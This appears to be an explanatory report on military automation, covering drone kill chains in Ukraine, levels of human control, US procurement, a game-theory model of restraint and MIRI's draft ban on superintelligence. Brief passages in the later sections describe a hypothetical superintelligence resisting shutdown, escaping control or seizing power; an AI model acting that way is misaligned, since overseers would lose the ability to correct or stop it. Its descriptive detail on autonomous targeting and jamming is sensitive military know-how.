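# Military automation without superintelligence: drones, robotic weapons and how far states should automate

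## What military automation is and how its parts work

Military automation is the use of machines to do work in war that soldiers would otherwise do. It covers moving supplies, sorting intelligence, flying drones, finding targets, shooting down missiles and, in a few recent cases, choosing what to attack. Some of it is forty years old. Most recent growth comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides build millions of unmanned vehicles, and from advances in artificial intelligence (AI) that let cheap software recognise a truck in a video.

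Governments have to choose how much of an attack to hand to a machine and how capable an AI to build for the purpose. These choices are separate, though easy to confuse. A state could let an inexpensive drone with simple software pick its own targets, or it could use a very capable model only to draft plans for officers to approve. Some people want states to stop short of building general AI, which would do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence, which would be substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Whether an army could accept that limit and still match its rivals depends on how capable an AI each military job needs.

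### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. An artillery battery in 1916 already followed these steps, with an observer, a map, a gun and someone to report where the shell fell. Software can now do part of nearly every step, but rarely a whole step.

Military automation begins with surveillance. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, describes tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text arriving every day. The data go into Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map, and are too much for any staff to look through. Software ranks the live drone feeds by how much is happening in them,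 but people still did most of the classifying and logging when the report was written.

Detection by sound is easier to automate. A Ukrainian system called Zvook uses microphones and curved acoustic mirrors to detect drones up to 4.8 km away and cruise missiles up to 6.9 km away. Each station costs about $500. A small computer behind the mirror filters out cars and birds, classifies the remaining sounds, and usually puts a warning on the Delta map within 12 seconds. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent. Radars reveal their position when they transmit, so Ukrainian crews can leave many of them off until the microphones raise an alert. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the model.

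The next step is recognition, for which developers train a model on thousands of labelled pictures until it can identify objects in a video frame. Ukraine's defence ministry built a large labelled dataset for this, plus a separate test set showing the same tanks in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. CSIS reports that recognition software on drones used to work at 300 metres and now works at about a kilometre in combat, or two in good conditions. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer, finds that such models handle fixed categories of equipment reasonably well but struggle with context, such as telling a working vehicle from a wreck or a combatant from a civilian. CSIS says the software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, yet US Marines once fooled an AI camera by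 hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. These accounts can both be true, because a model can do well against disguises like those in its training data and badly against new ones. CSIS itself notes that the models need constant fresh data.

Most aircraft navigate by satellite, which electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radio links and satellite navigation) disrupts. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Russian jamming has drastically cut the effectiveness of Western guided munitions in Ukraine, and anyone can buy a basic jammer for a few dozen dollars. One substitute is inertial navigation, in which sensors measure every turn and acceleration and a computer adds them up from a known starting point, though small errors accumulate. Another is visual navigation, which compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Steckler points out that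 this suits aircraft flying high, for which satellite images are plentiful. An FPV drone, the small, cheap kind that a pilot flies through its own camera, skims the ground, where no such pictures are available. Smoke and rain impair visual navigation at any height.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target already chosen, even if the radio link fails. In Ukraine it often comes as an add-on module smaller than a bar of soap, containing a chip with the software and sometimes a camera. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, supplies such modules for $300 a drone.

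Interception requires the whole chain to run in seconds. When a missile is heading for a ship, there is no time for an analyst to study a map, so the defensive system itself detects the missile, tracks it and fires. Militaries gave this job to machines long before modern AI because people could not do it fast enough.

Drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, are still mostly undeveloped. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that 10,000 drones cooperating would be very different from 10,000 drones each looking for its own target. Armies have squads, platoons and companies, he said, because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one. A swarm would not have that limit. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens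 of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely, so it was not a swarm. CSIS found that swarming was still limited to small experiments, and in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of the art "overstated".

Planning connects the steps. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for people to approve. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to the American military. The last step is checking the result. In Ukraine, operators watching the drone feeds log destroyed vehicles and artillery hits on the shared map, which helps in planning the next attack.

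### One attack, flown twice

A military truck is parked under trees a few kilometres behind the front. A reconnaissance drone's camera finds it, and an analyst marks it on the map. A pilot then launches an FPV drone and flies it by hand the whole way, using the video to find the route, spot the truck among the branches and keep it in the middle of the picture until impact. A second drone overhead shows whether the truck burned.

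The pilot needs a working radio link to control the drone. Jamming can cut the link, and terrain or the curve of the earth can block it as the drone descends towards the ground, when the pilot needs it most. Some units avoid these problems without AI by connecting the drone to the pilot with a fibre-optic cable that unspools as it flies.

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until a target, such as a truck, comes into view. The pilot selects the target on the screen, and the software locks on and steers the drone from then on, even if the signal drops. The Bumblebee, a drone that companies led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt supply to Ukraine, can complete an attack alone once a person has selected the target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. CSIS reports that more attacks succeed with terminal guidance and that pilots need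 far less skill. Soldiers can learn the automated modes in half an hour to a day.

This second drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning it attacks only targets a person has chosen. But once the live link to the pilot is gone, nobody can turn the drone away if a civilian walks up to the truck in the last seconds.

A drone that already carries a camera, a recognition model and steering software would need little new hardware to pick its own targets. It would need a set of categories to attack, an area to search, a rule for choosing when several objects match, and permission to attack without the pilot's confirmation. The hard part is judgement, because the software has only the picture and its categories, while a pilot may also know that a truck has been a wreck since Tuesday or that aid workers use the road.

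On July 6, 2026, a flight similar to this third one killed a 19-year-old student and two men when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone towards that station, and that software trained to recognise propane tanks was to select the exact target on arrival. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up beside it.

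The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another account of the same investigation, sets out their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator. About six flew together and none transmitted. The experts found pictures of the terrain on an unencrypted computer, along with code showing which kinds of object the system could recognise and attack. The code suggests that the machine chose its targets. The missing antenna alone is weak evidence of this, since a drone flying to a fixed point on the map does not need one either. The reporters photographed computers from two wrecks, and Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed that they were its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. The published material does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three.

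A person can also let the machine choose its target within limits. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed its target itself but relied on a map that a human had drawn. In this case, the human decision comes earlier and covers a place instead of an object.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify these arrangements by the person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as the pilot does in the second flight by picking out the truck. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Scharre gives the example of a US Navy warship whose air defences have an automatic mode. Once the crew switches it on, the system detects incoming threats and shoots them down. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part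 in the attack once the system is running. The Zaporizhzhia drone fits that description because somebody chose the petrol station before launch, and the drone had no antenna through which anyone could intervene afterwards.

These labels describe how people are using a weapon at a given moment, and the same weapon can move between them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. It may wait for human authorisation on one mission and attack without it on the next. Writers also use the labels loosely. CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as "human-in-the-loop" but explains that operators can override the autonomous functions, which by the usual definition puts them on the loop.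 The distinction matters because if the operator does nothing, a weapon with a person on the loop can still attack, whereas one with a person in the loop cannot.

### Why "automated" shades into "autonomous"

Engineers cannot say where automated weapons end and autonomous ones begin, although people often assume that the first follow fixed rules and the second decide for themselves. Transformer quotes a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross that found "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems" and no general agreement on what the words mean. Transformer compares this to cars, where cruise control automates one part of driving without making the car self-driving. Scharre uses the same comparison, adding lane keeping, automatic braking and self-parking, and sees militaries automating one task after another in the same way.

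CSIS tries to distinguish automated systems, which execute steps that people programmed, from autonomous ones, which can decide how to reach a goal. But a weapon with more sophisticated software doesn't necessarily attack with less human control. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, homes in on enemy radars using simple, predictable tracking functions. It has no modern AI, yet Simmons-Edler and colleagues count it as an early autonomous weapon because it finds and attacks its target without further human action. An FPV drone with a neural network for terminal guidance has much more sophisticated software, but a person still chooses its target. The American definition of an autonomous weapon is based on whether it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics say this could include even naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

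Ukraine had no legal definition of "autonomous" when CSIS wrote, and people there often used the word to mean only that nobody was on board. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would set the word aside and look at behaviour. They ask whether a system needs machine learning to function, with the particular failures that brings, and whether the learned part contributes to a decision to use lethal force. That test would cover some decision-support systems that never fire anything, and it would leave out the Harpy. It helps identify weapons that may fail in unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't help establish who chose the target. For that, it is better to ask whether a person or a machine carried out each step of the kill chain.

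### Why small drones carry small models

A drone that has to recognise things for itself needs an onboard computer. The computer adds weight, draws on the same battery as the motors, and gives off heat in a tiny airframe. Its weight and power use reduce the drone's range or payload. Engineers speak of limits on size, weight and power, and a cheap drone that will fly only once also has a limit on price.

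Onboard software also has little time to process what it sees. CSIS notes that real-time recognition means analysing 30 or more video frames a second, each with millions of pixels, which leaves at most about 33 milliseconds a frame. Large models cannot run that fast on a small chip. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that run on such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and that models which reason through a problem take far longer than a battle allows. Extra sensors help with navigation but add to the weight problem. Waymo's self-driving cars carry bulky sensors and large batteries and drive on roads mapped in advance, but Waymo still employs people to advise them remotely when they get stuck.

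The Ukrainian defence ministry's team found, however, that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, analysed drone video much more accurately than one comprehensive model. Developers can also retrain a small model quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage paint or nets.

The alternative is to run the large model in a data centre and connect the drone to it by radio. Engineers call computing on the weapon itself "edge" and computing in a distant data centre "cloud". The cloud can run the most capable models, but the drone reaches them through a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam. Even a good link adds delay. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers ten metres while it waits half a second for an answer.

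OpenAI built part of its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon on this distinction. It said it would offer its models only through the cloud, so they could not direct fully autonomous weapons, which need their AI on board. Its rival Anthropic rejects this reasoning, according to reporting in The Atlantic cited by Transformer, because battlefield drones can belong to networks that include cloud data centres, and militaries will want to keep them connected whenever they can. Transformer describes drones in Ukraine on which a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, makes the split-second judgement about whether something is a target, while the rest of the work happens in the cloud. OpenAI's argument is sound for the last seconds of an attack under jamming, but much weaker for the earlier stages of the kill chain, which a cloud-only rule leaves unrestricted.

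### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and superintelligence

Nearly all the AI on the drones described so far is narrow, meaning it is built for one kind of task. Zvook's sound model can tell a helicopter from a cruise missile, but it can't do anything else. A model that recognises vehicles cannot read a prisoner's statement or assess whether a bridge is worth destroying. Narrow AI can be fast at its task, cheap, and small enough to run on a drone.

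A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind Claude and ChatGPT, handles many kinds of task. In a headquarters it can summarise reports, answer questions about them, compare plans and write software. Maven, which dates from 2017, relied for most of its life on computer vision, a narrow technology that finds objects in images, but has more recently added general-purpose models. Steckler cites an official of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, which streamlined the operators' work, raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed and do not show whether the targets were the right ones. Steckler doubts that the American bombing of Iran, which used Maven, achieved much strategically.

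General-purpose models have had far less effect on the weapon itself. Drones that combine camera images with language-based reasoning might one day be able to tell a wreck from a working truck, but they are still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. The drone in Zaporizhzhia didn't need such a model. It had a module that anyone can buy and, if the investigators are right, software that could recognize a few kinds of object. A weapon can therefore be fully autonomous with very limited intelligence, and a ban on more general AI would not stop such weapons.

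Nobody has built a superintelligence, so any claim about its value in war is a forecast. By definition, it would outdo people at every cognitive task. Besides identifying trucks or speeding up a targeting cell, it could plan the campaign, design weapons, find vulnerabilities in the enemy's computer networks, and advise on whether to fight at all, each better than the best human staff. Progress in narrow AI does not lead to superintelligence by itself, since making a system better at recognising trucks does not enable it to do other tasks.

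### From ship defences to the drone war

Countries have had air and missile defences with automatic modes since at least the 1980s, according to Scharre, for attacks too fast for people to answer. Militaries have rarely used those modes in combat. The American Patriot air-defence system was involved in friendly-fire incidents when it was used in war in 2003. The Harpy drone extended automatic attack from defence to offence in the 1980s, though only against radars, which can be located by their transmissions. Steckler notes that American weapons also had target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation for decades before anyone called these features AI. He thinks the main change is how many such weapons armies can now afford.

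Private companies in Ukraine began building high-altitude reconnaissance drones after Russia's first invasion in 2014. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, both armies took up small drones on an unprecedented scale. Early Ukrainian FPV drones mostly had seven-inch propellers, but by the time of the CSIS study, nine- and ten-inch models that carry more and fly further had replaced them. Jamming spread along with the drones, and terminal guidance followed as a way to counter it. In 2024, Ukraine built about 2 million drones, and its forces began buying 10,000 with AI enhancements.

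Drones may already have attacked targets autonomously in Ukraine by March 2025, when CSIS wrote that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. In June 2026 the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist about a Ukrainian trial some two years earlier in which drones found and hit targets by themselves after launch. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, a Swiss report on the trial, says that they killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck, while Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, says only that they may have killed people. The story rests on Kokhanovskyi's word alone. If it is true, the strike in Zaporizhzhia was not the first time in this war that a drone killed people without a human choosing the target. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, says only that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first Russia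 had inflicted with no human in the loop.

Russia and Ukraine are still experimenting with autonomous weapons. Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is using Russian-annexed Crimea to test AI that selects targets independently.

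## The case for automating forces quickly

The United States made rapid automation official policy in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued a new AI strategy. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and judges that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend.

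Hegseth's orders cover office work as well as fighting. Suppliers must be able to deliver the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by law, and exercises that make no real use of AI may lose funding. One of seven flagship projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, is developing AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a kill chain. Hegseth does not order officials to take people out of attack decisions, but he tells them to measure how fast each project runs in operation, and having a person check every target slows a project down.

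### What autonomy offers in battle

Jamming gives armies the most immediate reason to automate. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that chips are becoming cheap enough to put capable AI in every drone, which would make drones less dependent on radio links the enemy can jam. Ferguson is a technology investor with holdings in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, so he stands to gain from what he recommends. But Scharre, who is far more cautious, accepts part of the argument. He told 80,000 Hours that without autonomous weapons, a swarm has no good way to destroy enemy radars while its communications are jammed. Terminal guidance is enough for many other attacks, because jamming calls for full autonomy only when the drone must find its target after losing the link.

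Speed matters too, especially in defence. Ferguson says that only AI could stop an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones or hypersonic missiles. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence who did much to bring AI into the American military, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. A military that distrusts its own machines might still feel forced to match its rivals. Scharre compares this to stock trading, where competition pushed firms into trading faster than people can follow. He fears that fighting at such speeds could escalate before leaders can stop it, but notes that missiles and aircraft still take time to reach their targets. An exchange of missiles might last hours and a ground invasion days or weeks, which leaves people time to make many of the decisions.

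Autonomy also lets one person use more weapons. Scharre says 10,000 remotely flown drones need 10,000 pilots, whereas one person could launch an autonomous swarm of 100. Training another pilot takes time and money, but copying software costs almost nothing. Ferguson adds that no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and that a weapon without a crew can be smaller, faster, cheaper and disposable. Remotely controlled weapons already have the advantages of carrying no crew.

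### Ukraine's shortage of soldiers

Reducing the need for people matters most to a country that is short of them. Ukraine is fighting a neighbour with a far larger population, and Mykhailo Fedorov wants machines to do the jobs in which its infantry suffers the heaviest losses. He launched what he calls an Army of Robots at a technology conference in Lviv on September 26, 2026. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) quotes his slogan, "Robots should fight, not people." Humanoid robots would begin with simple chores such as reloading a machine gun. Later, they and other ground robots would clear mines, evacuate the wounded and approach enemy positions. Fedorov wants a humanoid robot to strike a Russian soldier within six months, and robots and drones to take a Russian position with no infantry in the assault within a year.

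Fedorov is pursuing this as a private venture. He is founding a company with backing from Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and plans to link it to a network of defence firms that test their machines with Ukrainian units. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister in July 2026 after six months in office (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*). Sources cited in *Why Zelensky Removed Fedorov as Ukraine’s Defense Minister* (Osmanqizi, 2026) blamed the dismissal on his dispute with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrsky, over technology, procurement and battlefield priorities.

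A robot can keep soldiers out of danger without being autonomous. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) includes a photograph of a machine gun mounted on a ground robot, a type of weapon that some Ukrainian units began using in 2024. The gunner aims it with a tablet, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away. Autonomy could keep more soldiers out of danger by letting one operator run several such guns, or by keeping the guns working under jamming.

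Scharre doubts that automation will make war less bloody overall. He recalls that the inventor of the Gatling gun hoped a faster gun would mean fewer soldiers on the battlefield. Its successors, the machine guns of the First World War, killed on an enormous scale. Scharre also expects people to stay near the front, partly because short radio links are easier to protect. He and Fedorov could both be right, since Scharre is discussing the total toll of war and Fedorov is discussing Ukrainian infantry this year.

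Ukraine's rules are stricter than its needs might suggest. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told the outlet that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Fedorov's account of the Crimean tests suggests that the rule may already have exceptions.

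### Deterring an invasion

Some advocates hope that automated weapons will prevent wars by threatening invaders with unacceptable losses. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American weapons company Anduril, argued in a 2025 TED talk that large numbers of autonomous weapons could deter China from invading Taiwan. Eric Schmidt, whose companies supply the Bumblebee drone, told a conference in Saudi Arabia in 2024 that the United States should give away its stored tanks and buy drones, since a drone costing thousands of dollars can destroy a tank costing millions. Both men's companies sell such weapons. Ferguson thinks the United States should already have built up drone production in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and that "drone walls" of thousands of coordinated machines could protect bases and shipping.

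The war in Ukraine gives some support to the case for automating quickly. Scharre notes that drones overhead make it hard for either army to gather troops for an assault without being seen. Ukraine also neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with explosive boats that cost it a few tens of millions of dollars, less than the price of a single large warship. But people steered most of the drones at the front by remote control, so the war is better evidence for cheap unmanned weapons than for autonomous ones.

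Attackers can use the same weapons. Scharre expects autonomy to make opening salvos larger, and American planners already assume that China would begin a war over Taiwan by firing missiles at US air bases in the region. Scharre thinks cheap drones help weaker states relatively more, but Ferguson holds that AI "strongly favors major powers" because the biggest drone forces will rely on huge data centres. If Ferguson is right, automation could help the United States defend Taiwan while leaving a small country without allies more vulnerable to a large neighbour.

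### What governments have committed to

The most concrete American programme buys small attack drones. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in summer 2025 Hegseth ordered that every squad have them by the end of fiscal 2026. Companies compete in trials for orders under Drone Dominance, a two-year scheme that ExecutiveGov puts at $1.1 billion. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the original plan was to buy about 340,000 drones, with the unit price falling from $5,000 to $2,300.

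Later statements are less ambitious. In June 2026 the Department of War said it had ordered 30,000 drones and would order 60,000 more in September. Its target was more than 200,000 by 2027, at about $3,000 each. In February a department official had told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the 200,000 would take until January 2028. Ferguson estimates that Ukraine uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, so the first 30,000 would last Ukraine three days at most.

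Larger sums would go to the successor to Replicator, a programme the Biden administration announced in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of expendable drones. Replicator had stalled by 2025, and Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon dissolved it late that year and moved its work into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). DefenseScoop (2026) reports that DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Trump administration requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Part of that increase probably reflects a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover all unmanned efforts, including training and upkeep, and would bring them under shared oversight for the first time. Hegseth has also announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

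By late November 2026, Congress had not agreed to pay for this. Puresource News, a news aggregator, reports that only $1 billion of the DAWG request is in the ordinary budget. The other $53 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reports that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to use it. If both reports are accurate, nearly all the money lacked a clear route into law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends extra money for drones and many other things, but warns against relying on "one-time infusions of cash".

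Chinese and Russian spending is harder to establish. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and Scharre says that Xi Jinping has told the military to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027. Ferguson reports that China is developing military swarms and leads the world in the software to control them. He expects Chinese manufacturers to build 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, though this figure reflects industrial capacity, not how many drones the army owns. He also cites Chinese displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones, but drones in a display don't face jamming or gunfire.

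Russia announced a separate branch for unmanned forces in December 2024. Ferguson thinks corruption and the flight of skilled workers have left Russia badly behind in AI, from chips to advanced models. This lag may matter less than he suggests for simple weapons, such as the drones tested over Zaporizhzhia, which use cheap civilian computers.

### Automation as a game between two states

Advocates of speed often argue that a state has to automate because its rivals will. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, can be used to work out when that is true. Suppose that states A and B each either "automate", letting weapons choose their own targets, or "restrain", keeping a person to approve each attack. In this example, with invented numbers, a state that automates alone gains 3 from its military advantage, and a state that restrains alone loses 5, because defeat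 hurts more than an advantage helps. A state that automates also loses 1 through accidents and unwanted escalation. If both automate, their advantages cancel out and each loses only that 1.

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −5, B gets 2 |
| A automates | A gets 2, B gets −5 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by automating and 0 by restraining. If B automates, A gets −1 by automating and −5 by restraining. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both automate and get −1, although each would have got 0 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

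More generally, let G be the gain from automating alone, L the loss from restraining alone, and C the harm from accidents and escalation. If C is smaller than both G and L, each state does better by automating, whatever its rival does. If C is at least as large as G, mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by abandoning it. If C rises from 1 to 4 in the example, automating alone yields −1, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. But a state whose rival has automated still does better by automating too, because it gets −4 instead of −5. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are then both stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

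If C rises to 6, restraint is best whatever the rival does. Scharre sees nuclear launch decisions this way. He says that if another country automated them, that would not make automating them a good idea for the United States. He compares this to biological weapons, which the United States has given up because they could too easily harm their user, even though some other countries may have secret programmes.

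Work's question concerns only the column in which the rival has already automated, so it doesn't show that automating first is worthwhile. Even in that column, the answer depends on L, which shrinks if the rival's fast machines waste their weapons or hit their own side. The game also leaves out harm that one state's automation does to the other, for example by starting an accidental war. Including this harm would not change either state's best choice, because B suffers from A's accidents whether or not B automates, so two governments could each weigh their own risks correctly and still create more danger than either wanted.

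Restraint can last even in the prisoner's dilemma if the states face the choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and each will automate permanently once it catches the other doing so. A state that cheats gets 2 in the first year and −1 in every later year, while restraint brings 0. Restraint then holds if both states value next year's result at least two-thirds as much as this year's. If cheating goes unnoticed for five years, they must value each year's result at least 92 percent as much as the previous year's.

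Ferguson believes states could not detect in time that a rival was automating its forces. He argues that software is easy to hide or falsify, and that no major power would let a rival inspect its most advanced systems. Scharre also thinks detecting automation is much harder than counting missile silos. A drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that does not.

### A contest of adoption

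Scharre rejects the idea that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. Scholars use the term for unusually high military spending driven by rivalry between two countries, and he cites an older Bloomberg count that put AI at about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. "That's not even a priority," he told 80,000 Hours. The 2027 request would look more like a race. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts drones and defences against them at $75 billion of the $1.5 trillion requested, or 5 percent, though this includes much hardware that Bloomberg's AI figure would have left out.

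His deeper objection is that the two countries are competing to adopt AI. American AI companies may be 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he thinks the US military is 5 to 10 years behind the American companies, so their lead hardly matters. The side that works out how to use the technology gains the advantage. Buying it is not enough, just as giving every employee a ChatGPT subscription does not transform a firm.

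Habits and professional pride can slow adoption more than engineering problems do. Scharre gives the example of two American services that flew basically the same drone. The Air Force had its pilots wear flight suits and sit in a mock cockpit on the ground. The Army called its people operators and was quicker to accept automated take-off and landing, but it insisted on sending the operators overseas even though they could have flown the drones from home.

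People who fear falling behind can accept all this and still want to hurry. Hegseth calls adoption rates "decisive variables", and his 30-day rule for new models is meant to close the gap that Scharre describes. Ferguson points to Ukraine, where drone makers in direct contact with frontline units release new versions within weeks. A country can't acquire that experience on the day a war starts. China has not fought a war since 1979, and Ferguson regards its lack of combat data as a serious weakness.

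This is a good argument for building factories, training operators and experimenting early, but a weaker one for letting weapons choose their own targets. An army can learn most of the lessons Scharre and Ferguson have in mind with drones whose targets people select, and it could change the software later to let the drones select them. It would still need to practise with the autonomous mode to avoid discovering its faults in combat.

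The argument also depends on what rivals intend. Scharre often hears in Washington that China will automate more readily because an authoritarian government does not trust its people. Chinese officers have instead told him that they distrust AI and want people to supervise it. He still worries that China's military may take more risks because it feels behind. If mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, the United States could overestimate China's eagerness and automate in response to a decision China has not made.

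## The case for automated weapons without superintelligence

Some opponents of superintelligence would let states keep modern drones, ground robots and missile defences, which they argue don't need superintelligence because they run on a different kind of AI. If they are right, a government could match its rivals' automated weapons without joining a race towards general AI. Most of these writers discuss AI as a whole and barely mention drones, but their claims can be combined into an argument about weapons.

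### Small models on weapons, danger in general systems

The argument starts from the fact that today's drones run on small, narrow models. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar point about AI more broadly in *Keep The Future Human*, his essay against building general AI. In the chapter "Engineering the future", he writes that some of the most capable systems, including those that recognise speech and images, are narrow and need much less computing than the limits he proposes.

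On this view, the risk of extinction comes from general systems. Aguirre worries about AI that combines autonomy, generality and high capability. He considers systems with only one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, among the least troubling. A drone that finds trucks by itself is in the same category. It can kill the wrong people, but it can't plan a campaign, copy itself to other computers or design a better drone. A more capable AI that had escaped control might, however, use a fleet of such drones.

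Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also think the gravest danger is an AI able to take power from humanity permanently, because nobody could undo the mistake. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They think humanity would probably survive the harm that people could do with AI as a tool, including wars and engineered diseases.

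If small models are enough for automated weapons and don't carry the risk of extinction, a ban on superintelligence need not disarm anyone. Aguirre goes further and thinks that giving up general AI would make states more secure. He writes that a race between the United States and China would only determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, expresses a similar fear in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent", whereas a superintelligence could improve itself and resist being shut down. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home, then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

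The choice between automation and restraint also looks different for superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, describes AI development as "a race to suicide". A leader who believed this would see no gain in winning. But a superintelligence would kill people in every country, whoever built it, so a state that held back would still be in danger from one that went ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want signatories to a ban to be ready to use force. They also concede that a reckless state might go ahead if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The ban therefore depends on what leaders believe about a system that nobody has built.

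Some people who fear superintelligence would also restrict autonomous weapons. In a statement on an ultimatum from the Department of War, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, said current AI is too brittle to make decisions about killing. He added that fully autonomous weapons would spread easily and could fuel escalation even if they worked. His objections are about the weapons themselves, so a ban on superintelligence would not address them.

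### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for such a ban in November 2025, as a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would limit how much computing a developer may use to train an AI model, counted in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The draft uses this total, a common measure of a model's scale, as a substitute for the model's abilities because nobody can reliably predict those before the model exists.

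The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve them. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models, many of which took more than 10^24 FLOP to build, would be limited separately to 10^23 FLOP. People could still run these models, so a military headquarters would keep today's general-purpose AI but could not expect much better.

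Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a well-funded university laboratory has about that many.

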